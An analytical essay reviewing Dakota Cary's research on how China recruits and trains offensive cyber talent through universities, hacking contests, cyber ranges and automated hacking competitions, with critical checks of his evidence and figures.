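# Dakota Cary on Chinese AI, academia and offensive cyber talent

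## Dakota Cary, his sources and the Chinese hacking system he studies

Dakota Cary is an American analyst who studies how the Chinese state finds, trains and equips the people who hack for it. He usually starts with the universities, hacking contests, practice networks, regulations and companies that produce the hackers and their tools, whereas most research on state hacking starts with a break-in and uses the traces to identify a culprit. He relies heavily on documents that Chinese institutions publish about themselves.

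Cary worked in North Carolina politics before taking a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dakota Cary* (2022), a short biography from when he testified before that congressional body. He then became known as a research analyst on the CyberAI Project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Dakota Cary* now lists him as an alumnus. By November 2020 he had published *Automating Cyber Attacks* there with Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), and he was still on the staff in February 2022.

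By 2023 Cary was a consultant at Krebs Stamos Group. Chris Krebs, the first director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, founded the firm in 2021, according to The Record's *SentinelOne to acquire cybersecurity consulting firm Krebs Stamos Group*. SentinelOne bought the firm and launched an advisory group under the two founders in November 2023 (SentinelOne, 2023), and Cary presumably moved with the business. In August 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Dakota Cary* listed him as a consultant at SentinelOne and a nonresident fellow at the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. SentinelOne sells protection against the hackers he writes about, but anyone who reads Chinese can check most of his sources.

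### Flaws, labels and agencies

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider break into or disrupt a system. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw, and a patch repairs it. Hackers prize zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet, because every user of the program is exposed. In January 2021 a Chinese group that Microsoft called Hafnium began using zero-days in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organisations use for email. Other hackers obtained the exploit before the patch came out and left small programs on the servers, which let them back in even after the owners had patched. Cary recounts the episode in *China's Covert Capabilities*, a July 2025 report for SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne.

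Hafnium is an advanced persistent threat (APT), a hacking group, usually state-backed, that researchers track under a label such as APT1 or APT40. Researchers apply the label to a pattern of behaviour (similar tools, targets and infrastructure), which may not match any single organisation. US indictments in 2025 tied four people and at least three companies to the name Hafnium. Cary is interested in companies and schools partly because an analyst who knows only the label does not know who employs the hackers or what else they can do.

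Two arms of the state matter most in his work. One is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, which in 2015 put its hacking units into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force, alongside units for space and electronic warfare. In April 2024 China dissolved that branch and split its work among an Aerospace Force, an Information Support Force and a Cyberspace Force. The hacking units went to the Cyberspace Force. Cary's CSET reports all predate this change, so they still refer to the Strategic Support Force.

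The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service. Its provincial and city offices run their own hacking operations, and *BIETA*, an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the ministry centrally supplies them with technology (Thorne, 2025). Adam Kozy, an analyst who testified at the same 2022 hearing as Cary, thought the MSS had in many ways overtaken the military. He contrasted its stock of exploits and mass collection of personal data with the military's older "smash-and-grab" intrusions (Kozy, 2022).

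The ministry's 13th Bureau appears often in Cary's reports. It has managed some hacking campaigns, but it also handles ordinary cybersecurity for government agencies. Its sponsorship of a contest or its office beside a university laboratory therefore does not by itself show whether the purpose is attack or defence. In *Robot Hacking Games*, a report on Chinese contests between automated hacking systems, Cary (2021) concedes this about the bureau's role in the first contest.

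In 2014 Xi Jinping signalled that the Communist Party wanted China to become a "cyber powerhouse" (网络强国, also translated as "cyber superpower"). Cary calls the slogan intentionally vague. Ministries then wrote strategy documents that gave it technical content. In his account, a university or company that has relevant skills but declines to help would be out of step with the Party.

### The argument in outline

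Together, Cary's reports describe Chinese hacking as a supply chain. Universities train people and sometimes produce research that hackers can use. Contests identify the best of those people, who can practise attack and defence on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Rules that took effect in 2021 require companies and researchers to report newly found software flaws to the government within 48 hours, which gives the state a supply of flaws that hackers could exploit. Contractors and government units draw on all of this. His testimony, *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), covers most of the system, and a later report covers the cyber ranges.

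The scale is large at every stage. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) count 54 Chinese hacking contests that recur annually. In *Downrange* (2022), Cary found cyber ranges built or under construction in 19 of China's 34 provinces. The stages form a chain only if people or vulnerabilities pass from one to the next. The clearest case is Hainan University, where US prosecutors alleged that a professor recruited students from campus hacking contests and paid students and colleagues for vulnerabilities used in real operations. The indictment also involves an intelligence officer. Further along the chain, *Simulation Meets Reality* (2025), a LABScon presentation, found that three Chinese firms under US indictments or sanctions for alleged hacking links also sell cyber range training.

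Cary thinks most Chinese universities with cybersecurity programmes only teach, and he describes the state's ways of recruiting hackers as typical for governments. He says China took its degree standards from a US government framework, its awards for good cybersecurity schools from a scheme of the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, and its robot hacking contests from a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In his view, the Chinese system differs in how close the military and the intelligence services are to its results. He told the commission that American agencies do not work with universities on offensive research for cyber operations.

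In early 2022 Cary forecast that China's capabilities would "blossom" over the following decade as more graduates arrived and research matured, and later that year he described China as having reached near-peer status in cyberspace. By 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, was calling China a peer in *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*. That fits Cary's forecast but doesn't prove that graduates and research drove the improvement. China could, for example, have caught up mainly through a handful of excellent contractors, with the mass training of students adding little so far.

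### How well does military-civil fusion work?

Cary often presents these arrangements as cases of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian research, companies and people available for military and security use. Stone and Wood's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, written for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, contrasts this policy with an American definition of "civil-military integration", which covers cooperation between government and commercial facilities in research, manufacturing and maintenance. It describes the Chinese policy as "state-led, state-directed" and intended to draw on every form of state and commercial power. In CSET's *Academics, AI, and APTs*, his 2021 report on universities with ties to hacking groups, Cary says the practical aim is to shorten the path from outside research to government operations. He gives the example of Shanghai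 Jiao Tong University, where tuition pays the professors and the military gets new capabilities from their work.

It is unclear whether the policy works as intended. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew attention to its inefficiencies and weaknesses (2019). In early 2021 CNAS published a paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai on the policy's myths and realities. Summarizing their case in Defense One (2021), they called concerns about the policy legitimate, since Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. But they thought the first Trump administration had exaggerated the threat. For instance, it tried to ban TikTok partly on the grounds that the company was an active participant in fusion, but could produce little evidence of harm to national security.

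Better data came in September 2025, when CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Traditional defence companies led, but newer vendors and research institutions also appeared to play a consequential part. The notices name 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. So the military draws widely on the civilian economy, and most of its suppliers there won only one award in two years. Cole McFaul, one of the study's researchers, said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that he was struck by the ambition and the range of technologies.

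Contract notices record purchases but don't show whether what was bought worked well. They also concern military AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking. There is decent reason to expect fusion to work better in hacking than in, say, jet engines, because most operators, as Cary told the commission, need only a computer, an internet connection and training. A student who is good at finding flaws in a contest can do nearly the same work for an intelligence service the following week. Despite her warnings about exaggeration, Kania (2023) suggests in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that the policy may have particular effect in new domains, including cyberspace.

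Still, the slogan is poor evidence by itself. The organisers of one contest described in *Robot Hacking Games* advertise the contest's "natural tendency towards military-civil fusion", and a defence-industry agency praises a cyber range in Guiyang for deepening it. Chinese officials reward that language, so organisers have good reason to use it even if the military is not involved. A jointly run laboratory or degree programme is much stronger evidence.

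### What the documents can bear

Cary uses university web pages to find course lists, research programmes and sometimes the employers of past graduates, as with old pages at Harbin Institute of Technology. He reads government magazines to learn what officials admire. One of them, *China Information Security*, which he read for *Downrange*, comes from the MSS bureau responsible for hacking operations. Funding records can be surprisingly explicit about a project's purpose. In 2019 China's industry ministry funded Guangzhou University and a PLA university to devise a way of measuring how well malware performs on a cyber range. For information that no Chinese institution would publish, he uses US indictments and leaks, above all the internal files of the contractor i-Soon, which appeared online in 2024.

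The 2025 Hafnium report is a good example of how he combines these sources. It starts from an indictment that named two men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, and the companies they worked for. Cary went through the corporate records and patent filings of Zhang's company, Shanghai Firetech. The filings list software for collecting "evidence" remotely from Apple computers, phones, routers and home appliances. Nobody had publicly reported Hafnium using tools against Apple devices. He also found that the firm's future founder had advertised a talk in 2015 on getting past Apple's disk encryption, five years before the company sought its patent.

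Examining compromised servers would not have produced this information, but the filings don't show that Firetech carried out an operation. Cary admits that the company may never have used any of these tools in an attack. He counters that a company selling them for defensive purposes would advertise, and he found no advertisements. This argument is thin, because "evidence collection" is an ordinary term in police forensics, and a firm with police or intelligence customers may have little need to advertise. The filings do show that a company under MSS direction claimed a wider set of tools than anyone had attributed to it.

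Some of Cary's flat statements rest on longer chains of inference than the main text shows. In *Robot Hacking Games* he writes that a laboratory under the PLA's Equipment Development Department ran a 2021 contest, and he treats this as a sign of growing military control. The evidence for the laboratory's place in the PLA is in an endnote. A 2015 paper lists three people as affiliated with both the laboratory and a Beijing engineering institute. As of 2016 that institute belonged to an older PLA department, which became the Equipment Development Department. Cary spells out the gaps in this inference, including the possibility that the three simply held two jobs. He is probably right about the connection, but in his testimony five months later he states it as fact, without the "should" he used in the endnote.

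Translation and missing context can also lead to errors. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists "APT attack testing and defense" among its research topics, and Cary reads this as a bold admission of the university's own APT work. But a laboratory that tests defences against other countries' hackers could use the same phrase. Cary has stronger evidence against the university, such as the location of its cybersecurity programme on a PLA base.

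Sources of this kind show well who works with whom, what officials say they want and where the money goes. They are much weaker on secret work and on quality. Secrecy should make Cary undercount, because the most sensitive arrangements leave the fewest public traces. For example, the full text of a 2017 agreement between the Strategic Support Force and nine universities and defence companies has never become public. Indictments also leave things out, and Cary suspects that the FBI withheld what it knew of Firetech's other campaigns. Promotion, on the other hand, should make the system look better than it is. A ministry magazine's praise for a cyber range doesn't show whether anyone who trained there became a better hacker. The only real test of that is what Chinese hackers do to actual networks.

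The supply of documents may also be shrinking. In May 2023, according to the Atlantic Council, Cary spoke to Bloomberg about Beijing's efforts to limit foreign firms' access to Chinese data sources. Many endnotes in his CSET reports link to archived copies of the Chinese pages, so readers can still check the evidence if a university takes down the original.

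## Universities that train hackers and research AI

In 2022 Cary told the US-China commission that Chinese universities help the state's hackers to varying degrees. Some only teach cybersecurity. Others steer students towards the security services, take research money from them or share laboratories with them. He thinks Shanghai Jiao Tong University goes furthest, by helping the military run operations.

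Most of Cary's examples come from *Academics, AI, and APTs*, which covers six universities. He wanted to know what AI research they were doing, since a university that has helped hackers before might pass them new techniques. The argument depends on how strong the universities' links to hackers are and how substantial their AI research is.

### Recruitment and operations

Zhejiang University and Harbin Institute of Technology have the loosest ties. In 2013 the security company Mandiant named both as recruiting grounds in its report on APT1, a PLA hacking unit. Neither directly took part in any known attack, according to *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research*, The Record's article on Cary's report. Zhejiang offers a class on writing intelligence reports. Cary thinks this would be of little use outside national security work, which is doubtful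 because security companies also employ people to write such reports. There is better evidence of Harbin's ties. Cary found old web pages showing that many of its cybersecurity graduates from 2008 to 2014 joined the PLA's 54th Research Institute. In 2020 the US indicted four members of that institute for hacking the credit agency Equifax, though Cary doesn't say that any of them studied at Harbin.

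Xidian University has a more formal tie to the MSS. Since 2017 it has run a graduate degree jointly with Guangdong ITSEC, a regional office of the MSS's 13th Bureau that managed the contractors known as APT3. The university handles admissions and awards the degrees, while the MSS office supplies mentors who work with students on research that meets the office's "actual needs". The students are already solving the ministry's technical problems while they train. Some of those problems may be defensive, given the bureau's other duties.

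Hainan University allegedly gave operational help, but Cary's account of the case is imprecise. He told the commission that the US had indicted an MSS officer and a Hainan professor in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* dates the indictment to May 2021. The defendants were three MSS officers and a hacker at their front company, and prosecutors described none of them as a professor. Prosecutors alleged that university staff helped the ministry find hackers and linguists, and that staff at one university in Hainan helped run the front company's payroll and benefits. The announcement does not mention campus contests or payments for vulnerabilities. SentinelOne's *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)*, a 2024 conference talk, repeats the claim that the group, APT40, used contests at Hainan for both purposes.

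Cary testified that in 2015 a professor at Southeast University ran a contest in which students could earn points by trying to break into the network of a US defence contractor. The year should be 2014. ThreatConnect's *The Anthem Hack*, which uncovered the contest, found a form showing that registration ran from 4 to 14 May 2014, and The Record also gives 2014 in its account of Cary's report.

The claim about points has a bigger problem. ThreatConnect, a security company, studied malware that targeted the contractor VAE and contacted a server address that had also hosted a domain named after the contest that month. The reseller that registered this domain also registered a fake VAE domain used in the attack, although it had registered thousands of others. The contest's organiser, Song Yubo, used an email address almost identical to the one in the contest domain's records. VAE confirmed a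 failed phishing attempt against it in May 2014.

None of this shows that a student attacked VAE for points. Nakashima (2015) quotes a ThreatConnect researcher saying only that it was "possible" the attempt was part of the contest. Cary also raises the possibility that Song was helping an operation from university equipment, alongside the contest's sponsor, Beijing Topsec. This fits the evidence better, because we can learn much more from a shared server about whoever ran it than about the contestants. Either way, the contest worked as recruitment, since its prizes included internships at Topsec, which does work for both the PLA and the MSS.

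Cary thinks Southeast's long-running research for the state matters more than the contest, and he is probably right. The university runs a laboratory with the PLA. ThreatConnect looked at five state grant programmes for information security research and described Southeast as one of only three Chinese academic institutions funded by all of them.

Shanghai Jiao Tong was closest to actual hacking. Its staff published papers with members of APT1, and APT1 hackers used university email addresses to register infrastructure for their attacks. This evidence emerged between 2010 and 2014. Cary concedes that the technical traces have "apparently faded" but maintains that the university "almost certainly" still supports operations. Its location on a PLA base and its research on network attack make that likely, but "almost certainly" seems too strong to me on evidence this old.

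### What the AI papers show

The AI research that Cary found at the six universities was mostly defensive. The table follows The Record's account.

| University | AI research related to security |
|---|---|
| Hainan | One paper on early warning of attacks that flood a network with traffic; passwords protected the websites of its cybersecurity school and related institutes |
| Southeast | Mostly defensive, including Song's work on anomaly detection (spotting unusual network behaviour) |
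| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Mostly detection of intrusions and malicious web addresses; some work on finding vulnerabilities and guessing passwords |
| Xidian | Finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities; detecting malware; defeating other AI systems |
| Zhejiang | Attacks on AI models, such as corrupting their training data, and defences against them |
| Harbin | Two papers, on classifying software bugs and analysing software behaviour |

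This research looks a lot like that of ordinary computer science departments. Even the work on attacking AI models is fairly normal. Zhejiang's NESA Lab openly lists a paper on "model hijacking" that AAAI, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2024. MERICS (2023), a German think tank on China, compiled examples of AI research that foreign universities had co-authored with China's certified cybersecurity schools or with universities linked to APTs.

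Published papers are a biased sample, since a university is unlikely to publish a technique that the MSS is about to use. Vulnerability research is also useful to both attackers and defenders, because the same tool can find flaws to exploit or to repair.

Of the 51 AI papers Cary found from Harbin Institute of Technology, 49 were about medicine. He suggests that the university is doing AI security research without publishing it, because it has clearance for top-secret projects. He also found hints of such research in government reports and laboratories' self-descriptions. ASPI's *Harbin Institute of Technology*, a profile by an Australian think tank, confirms the clearance and reports ten major defence laboratories at the university.

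Harbin probably has unpublished work, but the missing papers add little to the case. If many papers count as evidence of capability and few papers count as evidence of secrecy, then no number of papers could count against the theory. Shanghai Jiao Tong published many papers even from a military base. The 51 papers may also not be representative, since it would be odd for an engineering university full of defence laboratories to do nearly all its AI research in medicine.

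The biggest gap is between research and use. According to CSET's summary of the report, if AI techniques move from academics to operators as earlier techniques did, the papers may hint at what is coming. But the precedents mostly involve people, email accounts and front companies, so we can't learn much from them about how quickly a published algorithm reaches an intelligence service. Watching attacks may not show whether hackers are using AI, either. Staffan Truvé, Recorded Future's technology chief, told The Record that an AI-based algorithm would be almost impossible to distinguish from a normal one.

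Chinese universities have since moved well beyond anomaly detection. In November 2025 Xi'an Jiaotong University announced that its team had come second in a contest for AI agents that carry out cyber operations without human help (XJTU 2025). It was one of the six universities that signed the 2017 talent agreement with the PLA's Strategic Support Force. The team's agent looked for vulnerabilities and planned its own attack paths. The university presented this as a contribution to defence, and the 518 entrants included people from Carnegie Mellon and Imperial College London. Still, the agent is a working tool for breaking into systems, so it is much better evidence of useful skill than a paper on classifying malware.

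### Counting AI courses

*China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, July 2021) shifted the focus from universities' research to their teaching. China had certified 11 universities as "World-Class Cybersecurity Schools", seven in 2017 and four in 2019. Cary found AI or machine learning classes in the cybersecurity programmes of eight. Of 20 programmes certified in cyber operations under the American scheme that China had copied, only Northeastern University's offered such a class, and it was optional.

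The Chinese count of 8 of 11 is less certain than it sounds. Cary couldn't open the course lists for two of the other three schools, one of them a PLA university. He marks the third, Shandong University, as a "No" in his table, but he writes in his appendix that it offers a machine learning class to undergraduates and graduates. If the appendix is right, all nine schools he could assess taught some AI.

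He was also generous with some of the eight. The University of Science and Technology of China had no class combining AI and security, but got a "Yes" because students could take the two subjects separately. For Wuhan University, he relied on professors' web pages. Beihang University had only one relevant class, for doctoral students. Carnegie Mellon, one of the strongest AI universities in the world, got a "No" for its information security degree. If Cary had given the American programmes credit for AI classes elsewhere in the university, the gap might have been much smaller.

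A course listing does not show how many students took the class or what they learned. Cary says that quality is hard to assess and that the Chinese courses vary widely. He calls the programme "haphazard" and thinks its short lead would give China no significant advantage if the US acted promptly. He expected a slow effect, in which Chinese graduates who knew some AI would be spread widely through the workforce while American expertise stayed concentrated in a few places.

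He recommended that the agencies behind the American scheme add AI to their certification criteria, drawing on 13 pilot projects that the National Science Foundation was funding until September 2022. It's unclear whether they have done so, and the one-in-20 figure is best read as describing 2021.

### The Wuhan numbers

China's largest investment in training is the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan, a 40-square-kilometre campus begun in 2017. It combines a degree-granting school with a centre for short courses, company offices and two laboratories that probably do research for the government. Cary describes it in CSET's *China's National Cybersecurity Center* (2021). Wuhan offered experts a one-off payment of about $309,000 to come and teach, and the school planned to give students credit for contests and professional certificates as well as papers.

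Cary presents the campus as an answer to a national shortage of 1.4 million cybersecurity professionals, a figure from the campus's director. Policymakers wanted the school to produce 2,500 graduates a year, and the short-course centre could take 6,000 trainees a month. CSET calculated that together they "could train more than five hundred thousand professionals in a single decade".

At its target rate, the school would produce 25,000 graduates over ten years. The short-course centre, running full, would handle 720,000 trainees. If the total came to 500,000, about 95% would be short-course trainees. Many of them would already have jobs in cybersecurity, since the centre is mainly for early- and mid-career professionals. The centre also runs awareness classes for non-experts, and a trainee who came back for a second certificate might count twice. The graduates, who are the likelier source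 of skilled hackers, would fill less than 2% of the shortage in a decade. Cary acknowledges that highly skilled people take years to train and that the school is better suited to training them.

The figure of 6,000 a month is also an estimate of capacity from late 2019, months before the centre took its first applications. IntegrityTech, one of the two main companies there, had said in 2017 that it would train up to 3,000 people a year in person. The other, Qi'anxin, which now trades abroad as QAX, claims on its training page to have more than 13,000 alumni across four campuses, one of them in Wuhan. At full capacity, the Wuhan centre would train that many people in just over two months. The two figures may not cover the same courses, but the centre has probably trained far fewer people than the estimate implies.

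There is even less evidence of the school's output. Its first class had 1,300 students, due to graduate in 2022. That year a Chinese white paper, available in English from CSET, estimated that the national shortage of cybersecurity workers would reach 3.27 million by 2027, with universities training only 30,000 people a year. It also described a serious lack of people with practical experience of attack and defence. Such estimates often come from people who sell training, and they depend heavily on what counts as a cybersecurity job. But they give no sign that the shortage was shrinking.

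The school also had organisational trouble, because Wuhan University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology were supposed to form it by merging their cybersecurity colleges but had not done so. By 2020 they had settled for separate teaching buildings and dormitories and a shared cafeteria, though Cary expected them to merge eventually. In March 2026 the provincial government announced a separate cybersecurity university in Wuhan, which would enrol its first students that autumn, according to Global Times' *China's first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026). The state evidently still wants a dedicated institution, but it will be years before anyone can judge the graduates.

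### Two hackers from a petroleum university

SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice*, which Cary published in December 2025, complicates this focus on leading universities. It traces two men, Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang, who own companies that the US and its allies have linked to Salt Typhoon. This Chinese campaign broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies and collected calls and texts of US presidential candidates. In 2012 students with the same names represented Southwest Petroleum University in a contest run by Cisco's Networking Academy, which teaches people to use Cisco equipment. Qiu's team came third in the country. The academy's courses covered products that Salt Typhoon later exploited.

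The identification relies partly on how rare Qiu's name is. Cary estimates that China has about 3,194 people called Qiu Daibing, but this seems to be 100 times too high. If 0.27% of people have the surname and 0.000845% have the given name, the expected number is about 32, which makes his case stronger. A LinkedIn profile for a Qiu Daibing from the same university lists his employer as a large networking company whose name only partly matches that of one of the Salt Typhoon firms. Cary suggests this is because the smaller firm wasn't available to select on LinkedIn. The men are probably the same. But Cary also writes that the two hacked the telecommunications companies, and owning the firms doesn't prove that they did it personally.

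Southwest Petroleum was not one of the 11 certified schools. China's education ministry rated its computer science degree C-minus, the lowest grade. Cary concludes that a degree may be only a modest guide to ability and that employers should test applicants' skills directly. The same reasoning weakens his earlier approach of counting AI classes at 11 leading schools. If a low-rated department and a manufacturer's training course can be enough to produce skilled hackers, that approach will miss many of them.

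I wouldn't conclude much from these two men. Cary found them because of what their companies did, so their cases don't show how often weaker universities produce good hackers. They were also students five years before China certified its first schools, and the reforms may well have raised the average since. We also don't know how much the men learned from Cisco. Cisco's academy has trained over 200,000 people in China, and Cary stresses that the vast majority never attack Cisco's products.

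### Sanctions, visas and schools

In 2022, Cary told the commission that sanctioning the universities involved in past operations wouldn't slow Chinese hacking, because hackers need so little equipment, though it "might feel like a worthwhile policy initiative". He did suggest that the US consider putting Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named, to keep American technology and expertise from their other departments.

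He was right about ordinary hacking tools. The argument is weaker for AI agents like Xi'an Jiaotong's, since the most capable models need advanced chips that the US restricts. Withholding training looks harder. By 2025 Cary thought that courses like Cisco's might bring more risk than reward in China, which is replacing American equipment anyway. But once 200,000 people have taken the courses, closing them would do little about the skills those people already have.

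Cary would rather compete for Chinese graduates. He told the commission that they are among the best in the world, but that Beijing can put pressure on those who go abroad through relatives at home. He described a video in which police in China used a father's phone to call his daughter in Australia and question her about a Twitter account. He proposed offering visas to the families of Chinese immigrants. This would presumably help most with spouses, children and parents, and police could still use cousins and old friends to apply pressure.

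He also favoured continuing defensive research with Chinese universities, because a flaw that anyone reports responsibly gets fixed for everyone. He wanted more computer science teaching in American high schools, where early CSET research suggested that just over 1% of students were taking the advanced placement course. Expanding it would take years to affect the workforce, but unlike sanctions, it doesn't depend on China being unable to find a substitute.

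## Hacking competitions, cyber ranges and the automation of hacking

China uses contests to test its hackers and, since 2017, automated hacking systems. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Cary traces the contests for automated systems to an event DARPA held in Las Vegas in August 2016.

### Machines against machines

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, seven computer systems attacked one another without human help. A system earned points for patching its own vulnerabilities while maintaining its performance, and for proving it could exploit a flaw in a rival's software. An automated referee checked each proof and deducted points from the victim, but no system installed malware on another.

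Cary calls finding, exploiting and patching flaws the vulnerability lifecycle. In 2016 companies already used software to find flaws, but people still did most of the exploiting and patching. That year Mayhem, a system built by ForAllSecure, a team out of Carnegie Mellon University, won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems. It then played against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Mayhem was ahead of two of them during the first ten hours but finished last.

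Xu Guibao, a manager at a Chinese government think tank who had drafted national AI policy, called this the "AlphaGo incident" of cybersecurity, after the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that year. Cary finds the comparison "a bit hyperbolic". In 2017 Xu urged China to speed up work on attack and defence "robots". Later that year Wuhan hosted the first Robot Hacking Game, which copied DARPA's format down to the coloured lights on the server racks.

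Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won. Cary writes that it beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, but in his endnote he says only that an academic at the University of California, Riverside, who had taken part in DARPA's contest, probably led the American team, and that no source directly confirms this. A person familiar with the event told Cary that another Chinese team had just copied a DARPA participant's published code.

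China had held at least seven of these contests by September 2021. The MSS's 13th Bureau and the education ministry managed the first three. In 2019 a PLA university and the internet regulator took over supervision of one contest, and in 2021 the laboratory that Cary links to the PLA's Equipment Development Department ran another. Cary sees growing military control, but seven events are few, and he allows that the MSS may have moved its research in-house. According to Cary and Benincasa, by 2024 the format was also part of the Wangding Cup, which the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) runs. So several agencies seem to have adopted the format, rather than one handing it to another.

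Cary expected state hackers to pick up the best tools. He cited the Tianfu Cup as a precedent, because an iPhone exploit that won a prize there was later used against Uyghurs. The parallel is weak because an iPhone exploit works on real phones immediately, while DARPA's machines had only handled software much simpler than most widely used programs. Cary also says that nobody had assembled a tool covering the full lifecycle by 2021. Although Chinese policymakers discussed these contests as AI, he notes that the systems followed prescribed rules and none used machine learning. The contests are good evidence that China wanted to automate hacking, but they show little about its AI.

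After 2016, DARPA split its research on automated patching and exploitation into separate programmes, while China kept testing whole systems in public. Cary advised the US to consider holding public contests again, with prizes large enough for the winning teams to become businesses. Chinese winners received about $50,000, partly because government rules limited prizes, but he thought political pressure led teams to enter anyway.

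DARPA returned to public contests with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems around large language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and did not attack each other. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, seven systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task. The top three teams shared $8.5 million.

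This was close to what Cary had recommended, whether or not his report influenced it. DARPA also had the finalists open-source their systems, so anyone in China can use them too. That's probably a good trade, since open-source maintainers rarely have the money to build such tools themselves.

### Contests for students and professionals

Contests between people are far more common. Cary and Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, found 129 Chinese contests since 2004, 54 of which recur annually. They credit much of this to a 2018 notice in which the government told ministries to promote contests and tried to keep the best hackers at home. But their own counts don't fit that explanation well, because most of the growth came before the notice. The number of contests rose after 2014, when Chinese teams began winning abroad, and then stayed between roughly 37 and 56 a year from 2017 to 2023.

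The ten biggest contests together draw more than 100,000 entries a year. The authors stress that these are entries, not people, because they could not remove duplicates, and they filled gaps in the data with averages. They put peak participation in the largest contest, the Wangding Cup, at over 35,000 in one passage and over 50,000 in another.

Several contests help direct good players to employers. The Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which the 13th Bureau and the education ministry founded in 2016, sent 90 students from its first year to a three-month closed training camp, after which a committee recommended some of them for jobs in industry. Under the 2024 rules, every semi-finalist would be entered in a national talent database. The Ministry of Public Security uses the Wangding Cup to find candidates for its own talent programme. Cary and Benincasa found no formal recruitment scheme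 for the Qiang Wang Cup, which a PLA university co-hosts, but thought the military was unlikely to pass up the chance to recruit players.

They don't show how many players any agency hired. They acknowledge that even the talent database may never have started operating, since it has left almost no trace online. A contest would still help a recruiter who only read the results.

The study suggests that students may have attacked a real intelligence target at the Zhujian Cup, held at Northwestern Polytechnical University at New Year 2024. The event had requirements that are unnecessary in an ordinary contest on a simulated network. Entrants filled in a political background check and promised to keep the event secret, avoid disrupting the target, and help delete stolen data and any backdoors they had left.

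The authors say they have no conclusive proof, and a domestic exercise seems at least as likely an explanation. Chinese agencies regularly authorise attacks on real domestic networks as exercises, and the organisers would also want secrecy and a clean-up afterwards. The pledge refers to "authorized attack targets" and to "critical information infrastructure", the term Chinese law uses for the country's own essential systems.

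### Practising on copies of real networks

Most of the recurring contests run on cyber ranges from two companies, IntegrityTech and CyberPeace. A range consists mainly of virtual machines (simulated computers), so its operator can enlarge it cheaply and make it resemble a particular target. Cary argues in *Downrange* that this lets hackers rehearse an attack as well as learn general skills. He looked closely at five ranges with ties to the military or the security services.

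| Range | What it offers | Military or security tie |
|---|---|---|
| Guiyang National Big Data Cyber Range | Industrial equipment, contests and skills certificates | Part in "national offensive and defensive exercises" |
| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | Simulated power, transport and water systems | PLA teams in its annual contest |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | A supercomputer; ranges for AI, cars and industrial systems | Partners include a PLA university |
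| Zhejiang Lab | Industrial systems; AI research on finding vulnerabilities | A PLA university on an oversight committee |
| China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation | Attack and defence of space systems | Supplies the PLA with satellites and missiles |

Cary worried most about attacks on industrial systems, because they can cut off power or water. He and Daniel Cebul had written about such attacks in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020). *Downrange* cites that work to show that attackers can rebuild an industrial network from stolen data, and adds that AI may help them work out how to attack it. When Cary published *Downrange* in September 2022, nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack on industrial systems to China. He thought this might reflect Chinese policy rather than a lack of ability.

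Cary's main example of AI research on a cyber range is Peng Cheng Laboratory. He estimated that its supercomputer, which had helped train the Chinese language model PanGu, was half as fast as the world's fastest. The laboratory ordered an AI cyber range within months of opening in 2019. Cary also connects the laboratory with Li Jianhua, a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor who runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory. In 2018, Li argued that ranges should be able to copy networks quickly, which would help in planning attacks.

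Cary concludes from this that state hacking teams will "likely" use the laboratory. But the laboratory lists 59 partners, including Peking University and makers of consumer electronics, and a supercomputer centre of that size would attract military researchers whatever its purpose. Cary had good evidence that the PLA could get access, but no evidence that it had planned an attack there.

Later events involving IntegrityTech support Cary's choice of subject. In 2021 he noted that the company hosted all the Robot Hacking Games and owned the format, and in 2022 he called it the leading builder of city-scale ranges. The Record's *Company listed on Shanghai stock exchange accused of aiding Chinese cyberattacks* reported that in September 2024 the FBI's director named the company as the operator of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) linked to the hacking group Flax Typhoon. The botnet had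 affected more than 260,000 devices by June 2024. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025 over what it called "multiple computer intrusion incidents against US victims", Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

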